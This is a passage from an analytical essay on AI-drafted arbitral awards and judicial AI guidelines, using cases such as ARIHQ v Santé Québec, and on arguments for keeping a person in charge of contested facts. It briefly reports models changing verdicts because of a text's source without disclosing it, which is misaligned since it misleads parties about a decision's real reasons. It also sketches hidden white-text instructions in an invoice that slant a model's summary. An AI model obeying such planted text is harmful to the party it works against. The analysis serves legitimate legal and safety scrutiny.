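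The United Kingdom, by contrast, has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so signing it off without reviewing it is not enough. The Act generally permits solely automated decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person affected about the decision, let them make representations, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

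The EU therefore prohibits most fully automated decisions, with exceptions, while the UK allows most of them and adds safeguards afterwards. Because the UK approach relies on the person affected to object, it would probably leave many errors uncorrected, as appeals did in Michigan. But the Act does not give anyone the power to decide a legal dispute by machine. Judges and arbitrators get their power from other law, which generally requires them to use it themselves.

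### Secretaries, clerks and the duty to decide in person

Arbitrators have long had human help. In large cases a tribunal secretary, usually a younger lawyer, organises the file, summarises submissions and sometimes drafts parts of the award. Losing parties have occasionally complained that the secretary made the decision.

In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the South African lawyer Milo (2026) describes being that assistant. In 1999 he wrote the first draft of an award under the arbitrator's direction, based on the arbitrator's views. The arbitrator then restructured and edited the draft. The losing company learned of Milo's role from the fee note and went to court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work and the arbitrator had still "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

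Other courts have been similarly tolerant. In *P v Q* (2017), the chairman of a tribunal meant to email his secretary for a reaction to a party's letter, but sent the message to that party's side by mistake. The English High Court refused to remove the arbitrators. It thought arbitrators should preferably not ask a secretary for views on the substance, but held that asking did not in itself mean the chairman had stopped deciding for himself. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won arbitration awards of more than $50 billion against Russia. A linguist instructed by Russia concluded that the tribunal's assistant had probably written large parts of the awards. The Hague Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this would not justify setting them aside, since the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text. The Dutch Supreme Court let that conclusion stand in 2021.

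These cases help anyone defending an AI-drafted award, because they show that an arbitrator can adopt words someone else wrote. But Milo was writing up a view the arbitrator already held. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator produces its own conclusion on the evidence, possibly before the human arbitrator has formed one. It is then much harder to tell whether the arbitrator has exercised independent judgment, because the only written reasoning may be the software's.

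Several arbitration bodies have published guidance on this. They all leave the decision to the arbitrator but differ on how far software may help with the facts.

- The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC, 2024) provides that AI must not replace the arbitrator's independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. It also tells arbitrators not to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first letting the parties comment.
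- The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb, 2025) accepts that AI may improve both efficiency and the quality of decisions, but advises arbitrators against delegating the interpretation of facts if this could influence the decision.
- The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm (2024) encourages tribunals to disclose any use of AI in researching and interpreting facts. This borrows the AI Act's wording and assumes that some tribunals will use AI in this way.
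- The AAA-ICDR (2025) asks arbitrators to disclose AI use that materially affects the process or their reasoning.
- The Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC, 2025) leaves disclosure more to the arbitrator's discretion.

The CIArb's version is the hardest to apply. Almost any interpretation of the homeowner's email could influence the decision, so on a literal reading an arbitrator should not ask a model about it at all. The others allow an arbitrator to form a view first and then ask a model what that view leaves out. All five are guidance and bind an arbitrator only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them.

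### An award set aside in Quebec

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court had to decide in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) whether an arbitrator had gone beyond getting help and delegated the decision. A care home called Osman had claimed about $1,225,000 from the public health authority for 23 months in which, according to its association, the authority paid it nothing although beds were available. The authority refused in 2021. Their agreement gave Osman or its association 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but the association sent one in August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal.

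The parties chose their arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from an agreed list of ten. He heard half a day of argument on whether the claim was brought too late, and dismissed it a month later. In the part of the award giving his own reasoning, he cited three court decisions, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed. The law firm Gowling WLG also counts a reference to a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point. He cited no other authorities for his reasoning.

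An arbitral award is final, so the Quebec court could not review the merits. But Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure, and the judge held that this procedure requires the arbitrator to decide the case personally.

He reasoned that parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and integrity, so they are entitled to that person's decision. He added that deliberations are confidential so that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. He also relied on an earlier remark by Quebec's Court of Appeal that a decision-maker often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when trying to write the reasons. On this view, writing is part of deciding, and an arbitrator who delegates the writing loses a check on their own thinking.

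Under the rule, arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may discuss a case with colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons and nobody else takes over the writing. The authority pointed to earlier cases in which Canada's Federal Court had upheld immigration decisions made with a program called Chinook. The judge distinguished those cases because the evidence in them showed that an officer, not the program, had made the decision.

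Once a court finds a significant departure from the agreed procedure, it has to take three steps:

1. weigh the nature of the breach in the context of the particular arbitration;
2. decide whether the breach undermines the integrity of the process;
3. assess how far it affected the award.

The judge found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up checking the result. Because the invented cases were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably believe that proper research would have made the arbitrator reconsider. The judge set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. He added that an award might stand if the AI use was minor or a false reference concerned a less important point.

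One objection is that the court inferred too much from the false citations, which show that nobody checked the cases but not that software decided the claim was late. The arbitrator might have reached that view himself at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for authorities to support it. The court would presumably answer that he still had to write his own reasons. Its approach also has an odd result, because a new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again, this time on real authority. The judge himself cited a Court of Appeal decision on a similar point, which upheld a contractual notice period of 120 days.

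Other courts may follow the reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that the Quebec provision closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards, and the UNCITRAL Model Law, which many countries have copied. Courts applying those texts usually also ask whether the irregularity was serious or could have changed the result.

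### Invented law and misread evidence

The Quebec case was about legal authority. The parties agreed on when each letter went out but disagreed about whether the deadline was valid, so the arbitrator's reading of the evidence was not in dispute.

That affects how a losing party could prove delegation. Anyone can look up the reference for an invented case and find a different decision or nothing at all. The authority argued that the judge needed expert evidence to conclude that the arbitrator had used AI, but he did not, because the references could be checked this way. A misread email leaves no such evidence of AI use. If the builder's award states that the homeowner approved the extra work and cites her email, the email is in the file, and a careful arbitrator could have written the same sentence.

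Invented evidence falls between the two, since a party can check an award against the record. In *LaPaglia v Valve*, a petition filed in a federal court in California in April 2025, the claimant had lost a consumer arbitration against Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam. His lawyers alleged that the arbitrator had relied on AI to write the award. In support, they said that the award stated facts that were untrue and appeared nowhere in the record, that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for another piece of writing, and that he had been keen to finish before a trip.

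These are allegations by the losing side, and the signs are ambiguous because people also misremember records, especially after a long hearing. The petition had apparently not succeeded when Wolters Kluwer published its commentary, because the commentary describes the Quebec ruling as seemingly the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. The allegation is closer to the builder's dispute than anything in the Quebec case. If the award in that dispute referred to a second email that did not exist, the homeowner could quickly prove the mistake, but she would still have to persuade a court that the invented email showed delegation rather than carelessness.

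### When judges rely on false material

Judges face the same suspicion. In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge ordered them to stay where they were while the father appealed. The parties' lawyers agreed that this judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, misattributed quotations and a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*. They also agreed that the mother's junior counsel had not supplied the false references.

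Three judges heard the appeal in May 2026 and unanimously upheld the order in July. Two of them declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but made no finding on this because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. If Opperman had been able to conclude that a machine was "the true decision maker", she would have held that this breached the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case.

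She then went through the evidence herself, including the unpaid school fees and the father's spending on travel, and reached the same result as the acting judge. An appeal court can re-examine the evidence in this way, but a court reviewing an arbitral award generally cannot. The Quebec judge noted the same difference when he wrote that a correct decision might survive on appeal despite a breach of procedure. A homeowner whose email a judge has misread can ask another judge to read it, but after an arbitration she first has to show that something was wrong with the process.

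India's Supreme Court is much stricter. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, decided on 2 July 2026 and quoted at length by Justice Opperman, it set aside rulings by a company law tribunal and its appeal body. It declared that a decision relying on hallucinated material is no decision at all, even if only "an iota" of that material entered the process and whether or not it affected the outcome. This rule is simple to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their references. It can also undo a correct decision because of one fake citation, which is hard on a winning party who had no part in the mistake. The court confined the ruling to fake material that someone presents or relies on as precedent, so it would not help a party whose evidence a model had misread.

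Colombia's Constitutional Court looked instead at when the judge had used AI. Its ruling T-323 of 2024 concerned a judge in Cartagena who asked ChatGPT several questions in a case about whether an autistic child's family had to pay certain charges for treatment. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and reasoned his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It held that AI must not replace the judge's own work in interpreting facts and evidence, giving reasons and deciding, and it called for national guidelines, which Colombia's judicial council adopted that December.

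Asking whether the judge decided before consulting the AI is a sensible test of delegation, since a judge who had already decided cannot have taken the answer from it. The same idea is behind having a reviewer form a view before seeing a draft. The test's weakness is that a judge can easily claim to have decided first, and nobody else was there to confirm it.

### Rules on summarising and assessing evidence

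Courts have also begun to write rules for their own judges. The most detailed on evidence are the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the chief justices of four Quebec courts signed on 31 August 2026 and published on 4 September. These guidelines are recommendations, and they advise judges not to use generative AI if its purpose or effect would be to assess credibility, interpret contested facts, judge which facts are relevant, or write the reasons for a decision.

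Under the guidelines, judges may consider using an AI tool for a "strictly descriptive" summary of a document or a witness's testimony. Descriptive selection reports who said or wrote what, and in what order, in a way that a reader can check against the source. The guidelines distinguish this from normative selection, which is deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. Only a judge may do that. The judge must also verify anything the tool produces against the original document, recording or notes.

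A summary would pass if it quoted the homeowner's four words and gave the date, but not if it called them an approval. The distinction is clear for a single email but harder to maintain as the file grows. A two-page summary of 300 exhibits has to leave most of them out, which means treating those exhibits as less relevant. The tool has then made a normative selection, even if every sentence in the summary is descriptive.

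The guidelines also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions. The builder could put white text on his invoice telling any model that reads it to describe the extra work as agreed. A judge would see nothing unusual in the invoice, and the summary would read as though the invoice supported the builder. Checking the summary against the visible invoice should reveal the discrepancy.

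In practice, judges may have little chance to use even the permitted functions, because they are not supposed to enter confidential or identifiable data and, according to the guidelines, the courts have no approved and secure tool for this work. An optional checklist covers whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Such a record would provide the proof missing from Colombia's timing test.

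The Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger agrees with the substance of the guidelines but criticises their form. He thinks that limiting AI to neutral summaries ignores its strength, which is spotting inconsistencies (Vernier, 2026, *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*). He has a point. A model that flagged that the builder's statement and his diary gave different dates for the site meeting would help the judge, even though choosing to mention it is a judgment about relevance. The guidelines could allow this if the judge had already reached a provisional view and used the tool only to look for problems with that view.

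India has several sets of rules that conflict. The Supreme Court's draft regulations of June 2026 would let courts use AI to summarise documents if they have written approval and an officer verifies the results. The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* reports that the draft absolutely prohibits using AI to determine whether a witness is credible, and that courts would have to tell the parties when an AI tool had materially assisted the court. Under the text quoted in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), nobody may reach a finding of fact through an algorithm "alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI-generated information. This wording has the same problem as "solely" in the GDPR, because a judge who skims a summary and signs has still contributed a little to the decision. The regulations would take effect in a court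 only when its chief justice announces a date.

India's Gujarat High Court adopted a far stricter policy in April 2026. The policy bars AI from evaluating evidence or assessing witnesses, and Studycafe's *No AI in Judgments* reports that it also forbids using AI to sort, classify or summarise evidence. According to Scroll.in's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making*, the ban on decision-making and drafting applies even if a judge reviews the output. The American Arbitration Association, by contrast, relies on human review to make an AI draft acceptable.

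UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) are more general because they have to suit courts worldwide. They call for human oversight and leave decisions with judges. For now, training may matter more than the wording of guidelines. In its response to the Indian draft, the Alternative Law Forum, a civil-society group, cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of responding judges used tools such as ChatGPT for work and only 9% had received any training or information about AI.

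| Rules | Legal force | May AI summarise evidence? | May AI assess evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Recommendations | Yes, if the summary is purely descriptive and the judge checks the source | No |
| India's draft regulations | None until a chief justice brings them into force | Probably, since they allow document summaries | Not witness credibility, and no finding of fact may rest on AI output alone |
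| Gujarat policy | Binding on the state's judges and court staff | No | No |
| UNESCO guidelines | Advisory | A matter for each court | Not in place of the judge |

Justice Opperman's survey of other countries shows why the third column matters. She lists summarising among the uses that courts in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States generally accept. Her best-known example is Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge who used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and could check the summary against his own knowledge. But a judge has no independent knowledge of what the homeowner and the builder discussed on site, so a slanted summary of the evidence is harder to recognise.

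### The email that the arbitrator never opened

Suppose an AI-drafted award finds that the homeowner approved the extra work by email. The arbitrator reads the draft, thinks it sounds right, and signs it without opening the email.

This is delegation under every version of the rule. The arbitrator has not exercised their own judgment on the question that decides the case, and has no basis for preferring the software's reading to any other. The homeowner's agreement to an AI-led procedure gives the builder only limited support, because she also agreed that a person would review the result. The builder would reply that the arbitrator did review the draft, and that the rules don't mention opening exhibits.

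She would do fairly well on the three Quebec steps if she could prove what happened. The breach concerns the central issue, and it undermines a process whose selling point is human review. To assess the breach's effect on the award, the Quebec court asked only whether a party could reasonably believe that a more thorough check would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. She could reasonably believe that here because the email is so ambiguous.

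Her claims under other laws are weaker. In the EU, she could argue that the signature was fabricated human involvement, so the award was an automated decision, but the builder would point to her consent. In the UK, the decision might well lack meaningful human involvement, which would entitle her to ask for a person to review it. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the provider would satisfy Article 14 if it had given the arbitrator a way to reject the draft, whether or not the arbitrator used it.

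The practical obstacle is still proving whether the arbitrator reviewed the evidence. The platform could solve much of this by recording which files the arbitrator opened and when, and by making the record available if a party challenges the award. An arbitrator can open a file without reading it, so the log would not prove careful review, but it would show if the arbitrator had never opened the files at all. It would also protect conscientious arbitrators, as the evidence about the immigration officers protected their decisions in the Chinook cases.

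The case is harder if the draft accurately quotes four words from the email and the arbitrator relies on the quotation. The original might have a subject line naming the next stage of the job, or an earlier message underneath it that explains "as discussed", and the draft could omit both without misquoting anything. A judge who followed the Quebec guidelines would have opened the original and seen them. An arbitrator who relied on the quotation alone might still satisfy a court that the decision was their own, because the rule against delegation is about who made the judgment, not how well they made it.

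## The case for keeping a person in charge of contested facts

The Quebec court set aside an award even though a new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. If the first result was probably right, the objection to delegating the decision must be about something other than accuracy. The four main arguments for having a person decide contested facts concern who answers for a finding, what reasons the loser gets, whose values decide close cases, and whether anyone listened.

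### Somebody has to answer for the finding

Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, makes the accountability argument about construction disputes under English law. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A finding of fact can ruin someone, and the state will enforce a decision based on it.
2. The state should do so only if somebody can own the finding as their judgment and answer for it.
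3. A machine can't own a judgment or answer for one.
4. So a person must make the finding.

People generally cannot sue English judges over their rulings, and the court in an 1827 case explained that this leaves judges "free in thought and independent in judgment". Meliniotis therefore separates liability for a decision from responsibility for it. An arbitrator who signs an award undertakes to stand behind the reasoning and the result, even if nobody can claim damages.

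Meliniotis calls it a legal fiction to hold a developer or institution responsible for a machine's output in the way that a judge is responsible for a ruling. The obvious objection is that an institution can take responsibility for its machine by publishing error rates, hearing complaints, compensating people and correcting the program, and a judge, who is immune from suit, does few of these things. English law also lets parties name a firm of accountants, instead of an individual, as the expert whose determination will bind them. Meliniotis replies that people inside the firm exercised the judgment in every reported case.

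Michigan's fraud findings and Australia's robodebt are better evidence for keeping a person in charge than the point about past cases, which doesn't show that an institution couldn't take on the role. Both governments eventually answered for their mistakes, but years later and for thousands of people at once. If the Michigan program alone had made the finding, the claimant could not have asked an official why they thought she had lied, because no official would have formed a view. An institution could fix this by naming someone who must re-examine any finding on request, but that would put a person back into the process.

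The argument also counts against some arrangements that include a judge. Bennett Moses, in *Artificial intelligence*, writes that a judge who barely understands a tool and trusts its outputs is "very close to Judge AI", a system that replaces the judge. Such a judge can sign the decision but could give the homeowner little explanation of why the judge believed the builder.

### The reasons that produced the result

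1. A tribunal owes the losing party the reasons that led to its decision.
2. The reasons a model writes may not be the ones that led to its answer.
3. So a model's written reasons may not give the losing party what the tribunal owes.

Meliniotis draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a decision's authority depends partly on whether the judge can sincerely present it as their best view of what justice requires. He argues that a machine cannot do this because it "does not believe the reasons it gives". Experiments offer some support for this claim about machines, since models have changed their verdicts in response to a text's source or date without mentioning that influence.

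Sincerity seems to matter to losing parties as well. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) summarises research in which explanations satisfied people only if they seemed sincere and adequate.

But judges rationalise too, as Split-Up's developers argued when defending their program's explanations. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others that algorithms offer "far greater" visibility into what drives a decision. For example, a researcher can delete the late invoice from the builder's file and run the model again to see whether its output changes, whereas a judge would remember the invoice.

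Meliniotis answers that human bias varies between decision-makers, and that parties can challenge each decision-maker. A single model's bias could affect every building dispute. This is a good reason not to rely on one model, but it doesn't show that judges' reasons are more genuine.

The first premise is also weaker than it looks. English law lets the parties to an arbitration agree that the award need not include reasons, so Meliniotis treats reasons as desirable rather than essential. Juries in English and American criminal trials normally give no reasons for their verdicts, even when the defendant faces life in prison.

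Perhaps the homeowner most needs reasons she can test. If the award relies on the email having followed a site meeting about the extra work, she can try to prove that the meeting was about something else. Whether disproving that reason would change the result matters more than whether anyone had it in mind.

### Which mistake is worse

1. Evidence rarely settles a disputed fact completely, so someone has to decide which mistake would be worse and how much doubt is too much.
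2. These are choices about values, and they affect everyone who might end up in a dispute.
3. Members of the community should make such choices.
4. A machine is not a member of the community.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whose article Jotwell reviews, defend human judgment on the ground that it is "role-reversible." They argue that those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, and that software, unlike a juror, could not one day be the defendant.

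A short formula shows where the values come in. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the harm of wrongly accepting it, and B the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting the claim risks a harm of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it risks pB. Accepting it is therefore the less harmful choice when:

p > A ÷ (A + B)

If wrongly ruling for either side is equally bad, the threshold for proof is a probability of one half, the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. A court cannot determine from evidence whether ten is the right number.

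The objection is that legislators can choose the number in advance and leave the rest to a machine. Jotwell describes the ideal behind this, in which a pre-programmed robot judge applies rules so clear and detailed that they specify when they apply. The law has already made the main choice for the builder's claim, because it requires any tribunal, human or not, to treat wrongly awarding the $18,000 and wrongly refusing it as equally bad.

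Defenders of human oversight reply that fixing the threshold leaves other choices open until the evidence is in. The tribunal must still decide whether a vague email should count against the builder because he could have asked for a signed order, and whether it may consider how often builders in general make false claims. Meliniotis uses Aristotle's word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to see which facts matter most in a particular dispute. Legislators can write rules for the questions they foresee, but if they leave the others to a machine, its developers will have settled them through their choice of training data and instructions, perhaps without noticing.

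Some writers go further and want judges to have a conscience. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes this as recognising when a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and finding a lawful way to avoid it. The article accepts that conscience rarely comes into a case. It has even less to do with pure questions of fact, because a judge's sympathy for the homeowner can't change what her email meant. But a criminal jury can acquit someone it believes is guilty, which a system that only finds facts could not do.

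### Being heard

1. People are more willing to accept a loss if they think the decision-maker listened to them.
2. A machine can process what people submit, but it can't listen to them.
3. So people will accept adverse findings more readily from a person.

The best-known source for the first premise is the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research on procedural justice found that people judge courts by how they were treated during the process as well as by whether they won. This matters because courts depend on public trust. The *Sir Francis Burt Oration* (2023), an Australian lecture, describes judicial power as having a "consensual foundation built on confidence in the administration of justice".

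The argument also has a moral version, in which people deserve a human listener whether or not they would notice the difference. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because it lets parties take part by presenting proofs and arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues that legal procedure shows respect by treating people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* cites a related argument by Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes that a judge without empathy could not respond to the emotions behind a dispute.

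In the 2022 experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants read about a man called John who loses a case decided by either a person or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. One scenario depended entirely on disputed facts. John said that his new $2,500 camera had a smudge on the lens that discoloured his photographs, and the retailer denied it. The other scenarios were a bail decision and a sentence for manslaughter.

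In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine filing for divorce before a human or an algorithmic judge. The table shows how much lower the algorithm scored than the human judge in each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Algorithm's deficit | Deficit as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first | 1,710 | Fairness, 1 to 7 | 0.47 | 8% |
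| Chen and colleagues, second (bail only) | 5,086 | Fairness, 1 to 7 | 0.58 | 10% |
| Yalcin and colleagues, first | 608 | Trust, 1 to 9 | 0.93 | 12% |
| | | Willingness to submit the case, 1 to 11 | 2.78 | 28% |
| Yalcin and colleagues, second | 1,214 | Trust, 1 to 9 | 0.93 | 12% |
| | | Willingness to submit the case, 1 to 11 | 2.94 | 29% |

Participants in the divorce experiments clearly preferred a human judge, even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. The preference was much stronger when they were asked whether they would submit a case of their own. They trusted the algorithm even less when the story included emotional complications, such as a partner's mental illness, but not when it included technical ones, such as a mortgage. However, the couple in the story had agreed to separate, so these results concern trust in general rather than who should decide disputed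 facts.

The software's role also affects whether people see the process as fair. Sela (2018), in *Can Computers Be Fair?*, compared software with people in online mediation and arbitration. According to Yalcin and colleagues, participants thought the process fair when software mediated and unfair when it arbitrated. Sela questioned them after they had gone through the process, which makes the result more relevant to real disputants than a reaction to a story. Enthusiasm is limited even for mediation, as respondents in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) averaged 3.28 out of 5 when asked whether the benefits of AI in legal mediation outweigh the risks.

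### Why people prefer a human judge

If the being-heard argument is right, people rate an algorithm as less fair because it can't listen. Chen and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by asking participants whether John would feel he had been able to put his case, whether the decision-maker understood him, and how thorough and accurate the decision-maker was. They then estimated how much of the fairness gap each belief explained.

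| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap it explained |
|---|---|
| It gave John a good opportunity to put his arguments | 2.0% |
| It understood his perspective | 12.0% |
| It considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| It makes accurate decisions | 29.3% |

This counts against the being-heard argument, because the belief closest to it explained almost nothing, and a better machine could change the two beliefs that mattered most. But the estimates depend on assumptions that the researchers call strong and impossible to verify. The participants were also judging a stranger's case, and John himself might have felt differently.

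In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.29 points, with no clear difference between the algorithm and the human judge. Making the decision easy to follow added another 0.30. Together these gains roughly equal the 0.58 points by which the algorithm trailed the judge. People might therefore regard an algorithm that offers both as about as fair as a judge who offers neither. Many small claimants whose cases are decided on paper have such a judge.

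Adding a human reviewer has an even larger effect. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the fairness gap between human and AI decisions disappeared, even if that person barely looked at the case. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar result in a small experiment with 264 participants.

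The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. If people feel equally well treated by a careful reviewer and a careless one, a tribunal can't use their reactions to judge whether its reviewers are doing the job. An arbitrator who never opens the homeowner's email would satisfy the public as well as one who studies it. Because the empirical version of the argument would justify little more than having a person sign the decision, supporters of human judges do better to rely on the moral version.

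The results also differ between groups, which the averages don't show. Human review only partly closed the fairness gap among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of a seminar on the research, reports that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among white ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2024 American study in which racial and ethnic minorities were likewise more approving of AI judges than the majority. This may be because people who have less reason to trust the courts find a human judge less reassuring.

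### A machine that makes fewer mistakes than judges

Many objections to AI judges are about misread evidence and invented cases. Meliniotis thinks these problems are serious but probably temporary, so an argument based on them would be a "short-lived objection". He wants one that would still hold if machines became more accurate than people.

Suppose that researchers test a system on thousands of staged disputes in which recordings show what really happened. Judges get 12% of them wrong and the system gets 4% wrong. Later evidence from real cases confirms the difference. A government then lets the system decide disputes with no person involved. (All the figures here are invented.)

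The need to catch the machine's errors no longer justifies requiring a person. In 1,000 disputes like the builder's, requiring a judge to decide would lead to 80 more wrong decisions. A human reviewer could also add more errors than they removed.

The accountability argument still holds if AI becomes more accurate, because a lower error rate doesn't make anyone answerable for a finding. Meliniotis argues that any binding decision must have a responsible human author, and that courts must be able to supervise the process instead of just enforcing its output. He says a machine would fail both conditions however accurate it became.

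He treats these as conditions that no gain in accuracy could outweigh, so he does not say how many wrong decisions he would accept to keep a human author. That is hard to accept without limit. If judges were wrong 40% of the time and the machine 1%, few people would want a judge to decide whether they owed $18,000. Accountability would still matter, but it has to be weighed against the harm to people who would lose cases they should have won.

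The argument from values also still holds, for a reason that the phrase "more accurate" obscures. Suppose 1,000 people go on trial and 800 of them are guilty.

| | Judges | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted | 6 | 20 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 114 | 20 |
| Total mistakes | 120 (12%) | 40 (4%) |
| Total harm, if a wrongful conviction counts ten times as much | 174 | 220 |

The machine makes a third as many mistakes but convicts more than three times as many innocent people. Whether it is better depends on how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal, which accuracy tests can't determine. A legislature could deal with this by requiring the machine to make fewer mistakes of each kind before anyone uses it.

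The builder's file has no record of the conversation on site, so a machine relying on it could not always be right, and there would still be mistakes to compare. Even a perfect reading of the file might show only that the homeowner probably ordered the work, and someone would still have to decide what to do about the remaining doubt.

The arguments about reasons and being heard still hold in part. The homeowner would still want to know why she lost, in case hers was one of the 4%, although a machine could give her reasons to test. Most of the fairness gap that Chen and colleagues could explain should shrink if people came to believe the machine was accurate. People may be slow to believe this, since the study's participants rated the algorithm lower even after reading that it was highly competent. The moral claim that people deserve a listener doesn't depend on error rates.

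### An $18,000 claim and a criminal trial

The table gives a judgment of how strongly each argument still applies to the accurate machine, on the assumption that it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than judges do.

| Argument | Builder's $18,000 claim | Criminal trial |
|---|---|---|
| A person must catch errors | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| Accountability | Moderate, and weak if both sides chose the machine | Strong |
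| Genuine reasons | Weak, if the machine gives reasons that the parties can test | Moderate, though juries give none |
| Value choices | Weak, because the civil standard settles most of them | Strong |
| Being heard | Weak in a documents-only case | Strong |

The experiments don't support a sharp contrast between the two kinds of dispute. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, the algorithm's deficit was 0.35 for the camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The case for treating the disputes differently therefore rests on the stakes and on consent.

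Although the builder and the homeowner can agree on how to settle their dispute, and money can be repaid, Meliniotis would still limit their choice. If the machine finds for the builder and the homeowner then agrees to pay, he thinks a court should enforce the agreement like any other settlement. But he thinks the court should refuse if their contract bound them in advance to accept whatever the machine decided. He distinguishes such a clause from one that ties a price to an inflation index, because applying an index means using a reported fact, not choosing between two parties' accounts.

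His rule would protect a client who signed a builder's standard contract without imagining this dispute. It is less convincing if both sides choose the machine after the dispute has begun, knowing how often it is right. The law would then impose a less accurate judge on two people who don't want one. Parties can already bind themselves to a blind-bidding formula that ignores the evidence, so it would be odd to forbid them a system that interprets it better than a judge does. Accountability might require only that a named person reopen the case if either side asks.

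Criminal defendants do not choose to be on trial, and a conviction condemns them. There is a good case that this condemnation should come from people who can explain it and who live under the same law. "Reasonable doubt" has no agreed numerical threshold, so whoever decides a case has to make more of the value judgment about how much doubt should prevent a conviction.

Yet an innocent defendant would have good reason to prefer the machine. If it convicted only 2 of the 200 innocent people in the example, keeping the judges would send four more of them to prison, and knowing that a responsible person made the mistake would be little comfort to those four.

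A court could avoid much of this conflict by convicting only if a judge or jury and the machine both found the defendant guilty, with the judge or jury deciding first and without seeing the machine's answer. Suppose the improved machine acquits 38 of the 800 guilty defendants and its errors are unrelated to the judges'. Wrongful convictions would then fall from 6 to almost none, while acquittals of guilty defendants would rise from 114 to about 147. If the errors were related, the benefit would be smaller. But a person would still answer for every conviction, and the machine's accuracy would help protect the defendant.

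## The case for automating decisions on contested facts

If a conviction requires a judge and a machine to agree, someone must pay for a judge in every case. Supporters of automation start from disputes in which nobody pays for a judge. Their main arguments concern access, consistency, consent and appeal. Some critics of human review add that having a reviewer who merely signs the machine's decision can be worse than having no reviewer.

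All these arguments assume that the machine decides about as well as a person. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes testing this with opinion-writing competitions. He would in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beat human judges in them and its operators could protect it from hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports a lecture in which he said it would be hard to justify preferring human judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

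*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* objects that even a correct prediction of a good judge's decision comes from patterns in legal texts. A more practical problem for disputed facts is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong about what happened. The Polish examiners, too, at first found the models' drafts plausible. To test for such errors, Volokh's competition would need staged disputes with known answers. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, told the Lawyerist podcast that the association launched its AI Arbitrator only once it was confident that the system did at least as well as human arbitrators. That is the right standard, but readers can't judge whether the system met it without knowing what the AAA counted as a correct award.

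### Claims that nobody decides

1. Leaving a dispute undecided favours whoever already has the money, whether or not they deserve it.
2. Many small claims are worth less than it costs to get a human decision.
3. A machine could decide them reliably for very little.
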